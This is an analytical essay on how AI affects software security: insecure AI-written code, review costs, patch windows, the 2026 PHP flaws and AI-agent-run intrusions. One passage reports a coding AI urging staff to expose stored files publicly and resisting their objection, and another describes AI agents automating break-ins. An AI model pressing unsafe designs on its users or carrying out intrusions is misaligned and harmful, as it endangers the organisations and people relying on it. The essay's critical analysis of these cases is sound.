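Better models don't yet make review unnecessary, and they may make it more expensive. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions in Endor Labs' test, but only 67 were secure, and nobody could tell which without checking them all. Haynes assumes that an engineer paid $100 an hour would spend half an hour on each solution, so reviewing code that cost $672 to generate would cost about $7,800. Endor Labs has its own interest in making review look hard, but even at five minutes per solution, review would cost about twice as much as generating the code.

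### Asking for security and enforcing it

Asking a coding agent for a secure design, as Luttwak says somebody must, seems to help only a little. The agents in the main SusVibes test already had a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, its score for secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had it choose the likely weaknesses from a list instead, the score reached 14.5%, but working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Newer models may follow such advice better.

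*The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes two near misses that led staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks to distrust instructions given to an AI. While they were expanding a vibe-coded tool for making company videos, the AI recommended opening the stored files to the public. When they objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a safe alternative only after they firmly refused. The team also caught an automated account with permission to create access tokens for systems it had no need to reach. Koul and colleagues conclude that an instruction to an AI is only a suggestion, which it can misread or ignore, unlike a check that blocks the release of unsafe software.

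Moltbook could have used a very simple security check. Before each release, a program would try to read every table in the database with the public key and stop the release if it retrieved any private records. Schlicht wouldn't have needed to know what row-level security was. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology says in *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (Salmon, 2026) that a missing setting often doesn't show up in the code, so the program would have to test the live database. Nagli suggests going further and having AI tools turn the access rules on by default.

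A security check catches only the flaws someone thought to test for. A check for open tables would not find the timing flaw in the Django password function. Haynes describes a similar flaw in Vyper, a programming tool, where two lines in the wrong order create a vulnerability but the software still passes every ordinary test. Catching flaws like these still takes a skilled reviewer or, increasingly, an AI that can find and repair them.

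Gates also complicate Luttwak's rule that whoever builds an application must own it. If developers can switch off the check on their own applications, it becomes optional again, and those in a hurry have a reason to skip it. A company that adopts self-service security would therefore still need a small central team that controls the gate and has the power to refuse an application.

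## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An AI that finds flaws for a company's reviewers can also find them for intruders. In June 2026, Globes pointed out to Luttwak that Gemini could also be used for attacks. He compared this to an arms race in which both sides get every new capability. AI models, he said, are already "better than the best humans in the area of vulnerabilities". Because exploits are ready within hours, organizations can no longer count on having a month for repairs or rely on a "static wall like a firewall", a filter that admits or blocks network traffic by set rules. They have to simulate attacks on themselves with the newest models to find their weak points before attackers do.

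Luttwak expects systems to end up more secure, but he added that "those who don't respond quickly enough are in trouble". His forecast therefore suggests that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends mainly on how quickly each organization responds. For example, a bank that repairs its systems within hours could become safer than it is today, while a town council that takes a month becomes easier to attack.

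Luttwak had talked to the paper two months earlier about "dangerous" models and what they would do to existing defenses, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos, its restricted cybersecurity model. When the interviewer asked whether his prediction had come true, he replied that he himself had not understood "how quickly" AI would affect security.

### Hours to attack and a month to repair

The patch window is the time between when a vulnerability is disclosed and when an organization fixes it. Attackers who didn't already know about the flaw can use only the part of the window that remains once they have a working exploit. The hours of exposure to these attackers equal the time the organization takes to fix the flaw minus the time they take to get an exploit working, or zero if the fix comes first.

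In an invented example, attackers have an exploit 5 hours after a vulnerability is disclosed, and a company installs the patch after 30 days (720 hours). The company is exposed for 715 hours. If it had installed the patch within 4 hours, it would not have been exposed.

| Exploit ready after | Repair installed after | Hours exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 30 days | 240 |
| 5 hours | 30 days | 715 |
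| 5 hours | 3 days | 67 |
| 5 hours | 4 hours | 0 |

When the time attackers need to exploit a flaw falls from 20 days to 5 hours, exposure nearly triples at a company that takes 30 days to repair it. Cutting the attackers' time further, from 5 hours to 1, adds only 4 hours of exposure, while cutting the company's repair time from 30 days to 3 removes 27 days. If Luttwak is right about the hours, most of the remaining difference depends on how quickly the defender makes repairs.

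But organizations use the month to test that a patch works, as Luttwak acknowledged. A hospital that installs an untested patch in four hours might fix the flaw but crash its appointment system. The calculation also leaves out flaws that attackers discover before anyone discloses them, and stolen passwords, which no patch can fix.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, describes two cases relevant to Luttwak's unsourced "within hours" claim. Attackers used a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for employees' mobile devices, within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration exploit. They used a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI models, within 36 hours. Both are far quicker than a month, but two striking cases can't establish a typical time. In the Ivanti case, attackers had a published demonstration to copy, so they may have needed little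 help from AI.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has no product to sell, and it also thinks defenders no longer have a month to fix flaws. On 10 June 2026 it cut the deadline for repairing the riskiest flaws to three days and named AI as one reason. If those three days had started with the demonstration, an agency that met the deadline on the last day could still have been exposed to the Ivanti exploit for about 48 hours. Wiz's *Defending at Machine-Speed*, a product post from May 2026, goes further than Luttwak and says exposure windows had shrunk "from weeks to minutes", but it gives no figures to support this.

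### What defenders know about their own systems

The argument that AI could help defenders more than attackers rests largely on defender's context, meaning what an organization knows about its own systems and an outsider must first discover. Two Wiz employees made this argument in a July 2026 interview for Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter*. Gal Nagli, the head of offensive security, said that attackers "first have to figure out what's exposed", while the organization already has that information. Raaz Herzberg, who runs marketing and product strategy, added that AI gets dramatically better with more context. Luttwak did not use this argument at the Globes conference.

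Suppose an attacker and a retailer use the same model. The attacker can give it the retailer's public web addresses and any information they leak, while the retailer can give it the source code, the network map, and a list of which accounts can reach the payment records. The retailer should find more flaws, and can tell which of them give access to important systems or data.

This argument has several weak points. The retailer needs to have the information in a usable form, and the forgotten database in the earlier example is dangerous because nobody remembers it. Wiz sells the map that would supply the missing information. An intruder also starts to gain the same context by reading internal code and documents. The advantage shrinks for flaws in widely shared software, where attackers can read the same source code as everyone else.

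Wiz's Red Agent is an AI system that attacks customers with their permission. Nagli said it scans about 200 environments a week, and that Wiz finds thousands of critical vulnerabilities a week that an outsider might be able to exploit. About 30% of Wiz's customers let Red Agent run automatically. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and they all come from those scans, that is an average of at least ten per environment.

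Herzberg said Red Agent works like an external attacker, with no internal visibility. If so, its results provide little evidence about the defender's context and are a rough guide to what a criminal with a similar tool would find. Nagli described it a bit differently, saying that Wiz first connects to all of a customer's cloud environments and Red Agent then picks the most likely targets, which would give it some of the defender's advantage.

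Neither of them said how many of these vulnerabilities customers had repaired. Nagli conceded that the AI "still hallucinates sometimes" and needs experts to supervise it. He also described people who ask a model for 100 vulnerabilities and send them to companies, hoping for a reward. Many of the flaws don't exist, but the companies spend days sorting through them, so finding flaws with AI can take up defenders' time even when nobody is attacking.

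### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders had a large test of what AI could do for them. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for flaws that could let a stranger take over a server or read passwords from its memory without logging in. Wiz Research's account, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), traces the flaws to the way PHP handles fatal errors. After a crash, damaged data could stay in memory, and a later request might reuse it. Every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

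The weakness was old, and the hard part was proving that it could be exploited. An attacker would have to combine several flaws and adjust the method to each target through repeated testing. Tzadik and colleagues describe this as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Using AI models, they built working exploits and adapted them to several applications in hours.

This is good support for Luttwak's claim about speed, although it comes from the team he heads. It is weaker support for his claim that models beat the best people, because some of the best people were using the models. A less skilled criminal with the same tools might have taken much longer or failed.

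Defenders seem to have found the PHP weakness first. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites* reports that researchers used an OpenAI model to identify it before hackers could exploit it. OpenAI, which has an interest in this account, called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The head start let the PHP team, Wiz, OpenAI and the security firm Calif check a fix before the public announcement. Cloudflare, Akamai, Microsoft and others prepared protections for customers who couldn't install it immediately. Cloudflare's protection was a firewall for web traffic, so firewalls are still useful if somebody updates them as soon as a flaw becomes known. This is compatible with Luttwak's objection to static firewalls.

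Even so, the disclosure was disruptive. Government agencies and media organizations were among those that responded, and many operators deliberately took their sites offline that day. This ended the exposure without fixing the flaw, but made the sites unavailable. In the newsletter article *PHP2Shell*, Popular AI (2026) notes that the shutdowns don't show that anyone had hacked the sites, and warns that AI may make the remaining unpatched servers easier to attack.

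By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to these and other AI-discovered flaws. To answer that, one would want to know how many unpatched servers attackers broke into, and how many more they would have broken into if operators had taken their usual month to patch. The second number is very hard to estimate because a successful emergency response looks much like an unnecessary one.

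### Attacks run by AI agents

The best evidence that AI helps attackers more also comes from that autumn. McCarthy and Ramati reported on 23 November that suppliers had disclosed twenty more related incidents since Wiz's "Black October" post three weeks earlier. Requests to Wiz's incident response team had tripled. Publicity could explain some of that increase, because worried companies call for help sooner, but Wiz also investigated successful intrusions directly.

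Many of the attackers used free software that directs an AI agent through an intrusion. The most common package has hundreds of modified copies and is used by unrelated groups, so the attacks were not a single campaign. McCarthy and Ramati linked one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. The agents tried stolen keys, sign-up pages and open storage at many organizations at once. In one successful attack, they used stolen access to a company's private code, found more secrets there, and took control of a large part of its cloud systems.

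The operator sent almost every request from a different network address, using more than 220 addresses against a single target. A firewall that blocks known bad addresses does little to stop this, which supports Luttwak's remark about static walls. Firewalls can be targets too, and Sophos describes a criminal who used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 of them in 55 countries in five weeks.

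But the agents were clumsy. They guessed passwords in bulk, tested every page they could reach, and often labelled their own activity as a penetration test. Wiz's existing detection rules, which work whether or not an AI is involved, detected the campaign. Some attackers also left their own control panels open to the internet with the default password, much as DeepSeek had left its database open.

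This fits Sophos's view that AI is "compressing attack timelines, not inventing new attack types". In May 2026 Sophos found an intruder using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. The techniques were familiar, but work that would have taken a person weeks took days, and the intruder later used the results for ransomware and data theft. In an interview for *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026), Steve Wallin of IBM similarly argues that the speed and scale of such attacks make prevention and recovery more urgent.

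The evidence for this view is biased, however, because defenders mostly study the attacks they notice, and they would miss a quiet agent using a new method. Sophos itself says that AI assistance often leaves no trace, and calls the evidence for entirely new kinds of attack "limited rather than absent". It also described fully autonomous campaigns as unconfirmed at scale, but that judgment looks dated after the autumn's attacks.

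If Sophos is right, defenders don't need to invent a new kind of security, but they can still be too slow. A familiar attack that arrives in hours will succeed against an organization that knows how to stop it but needs a month to do so.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, doubts that better ways of finding flaws will change much. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. Companies already have many known flaws that they don't fix. He pointed to Anthropic's statement that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched.

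That figure is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic published it when it announced the model, and the owners of the software may have had little time to respond. Lindner's general point is harder to dismiss. Wiz agrees with half of it, writing in May that attackers work at AI speed while repair "lags behind". In an example from Sophos, AI investigates an alarm and recommends a response in minutes, but the customer then needs a change request, a maintenance window and up to 48 hours.

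Luttwak wants organizations to shorten this delay, so he and Lindner disagree less about what the bottleneck is than about whether AI can remove it. Herzberg thinks it can, with models that find, understand and repair flaws automatically. Wiz's Green Agent does part of this. It works out a repair and who should make it, and can send the fix to a developer or the developer's coding agent. Self-service security would also spread the work among more people. None of this helps a company that has to wait for its software supplier to provide a fix.

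*How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026) transcribes a February 2026 Google Cloud podcast with Bruce Schneier, a security writer who does not work for Wiz or Google. He said that if a customer's AI tries to change a purchased program every other day, the vendor won't like it, and the industry will have to rethink how it sells software. He also thinks many companies stay vulnerable because it is cheaper, since other people bear much of the cost of a breach.

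Schneier expects an arms race lasting several years. He thinks attackers will gain more at first, because much old code is vulnerable and they don't have to wait for procurement. In the long term he expects defenders to gain more, because a flaw they fix is gone forever and developers will eventually build AI flaw-finders into their tools. Luttwak also predicts an arms race that ends with safer systems. Schneier disagrees more with Herzberg, who said in July that defenders "may actually be in a stronger position" for the first time. In February, Schneier thought good defensive AI tools had yet to appear. The PHP repair supports Herzberg's view, while the attacks of October and November suggest that attackers still have the early advantage Schneier described.

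Luttwak may privately be more hopeful than he was on stage. Nagli, a colleague, told Calcalist that "Ami often says" the world is moving toward a time when there may be no vulnerabilities at all. That goes well beyond the "more secure" systems Luttwak predicted at the conference.

The number of flaws can approach zero only if companies fix them faster than new ones appear. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws. If the company fixes 100 a month and its new code adds 60, the total falls by 40 a month and reaches zero in 25 months. If vibe coding raises the additions to 120 while fixes stay at 100, the total grows by 20 a month, however good the AI is at finding flaws. Even if a company's software had no flaws, a stranger could still trick its employees into handing over a password, and Lindner says Mythos does little about that.

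### The forecast about Wiz's own interface

In July 2025, Luttwak told Konrad that AI might make Wiz's own interface largely irrelevant within a year or two. He was talking about the picture of a customer's cloud that Wiz had worked hard to make attractive. "It's great, but I'm trying to forget it," he said. The forecast is old enough to check, because the period he gave ends between July 2026 and July 2027.

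Wiz's product had moved in that direction by May 2026. Red Agent looks for weak points, Green Agent plans repairs and Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity, all of which a person would once have done by clicking through the map. But the same product post promotes a drag-and-drop tool for people to design their own repair procedures and ends with a customer's praise for the "Best User Experience", which suggests that Wiz still thinks its interface matters.

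The map's data, however, has become more important, because the agents consult the Security Graph to decide which flaws matter. Even if Luttwak is right about the visual map, the data behind it may be Wiz's main asset. The available evidence suggests that the forecast had not come true by the spring of 2026, but its deadline is next summer. Wiz could settle the question by publishing the share of problems that customers resolve without opening the interface.

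### What to measure

The patch window is the easiest thing to measure well. Researchers would take a random sample of disclosed flaws, instead of the famous ones, and record when attackers first used each flaw and when a sample of organizations repaired it. They should publish the full range of repair times as well as the average, because the slowest tenth of organizations may suffer most of the break-ins. They should also report the share of flaws that attackers used before disclosure, which should fall if defenders' AI is finding flaws before attackers do.

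Wiz could test how much a defender's context helps by running the same model against the same systems twice, once with only an outsider's view and once with the code and network map, and comparing how many real flaws it finds and how quickly. For Red Agent, the most useful figures would be its false alarm rate and the share of its findings that customers fix within a day.

All of these are steps toward what matters, which is how often attackers get in and how much damage they do. Counting disclosed incidents won't measure that, because disclosures rise with publicity and new reporting rules. Insurers could do better by tracking successful break-ins and losses per thousand policyholders, grouped by size and by how quickly they repair their systems. The data would support Luttwak's prediction if losses fell among organizations that respond within hours and rose among the rest. If losses rose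 in both groups, speed alone would not be enough.
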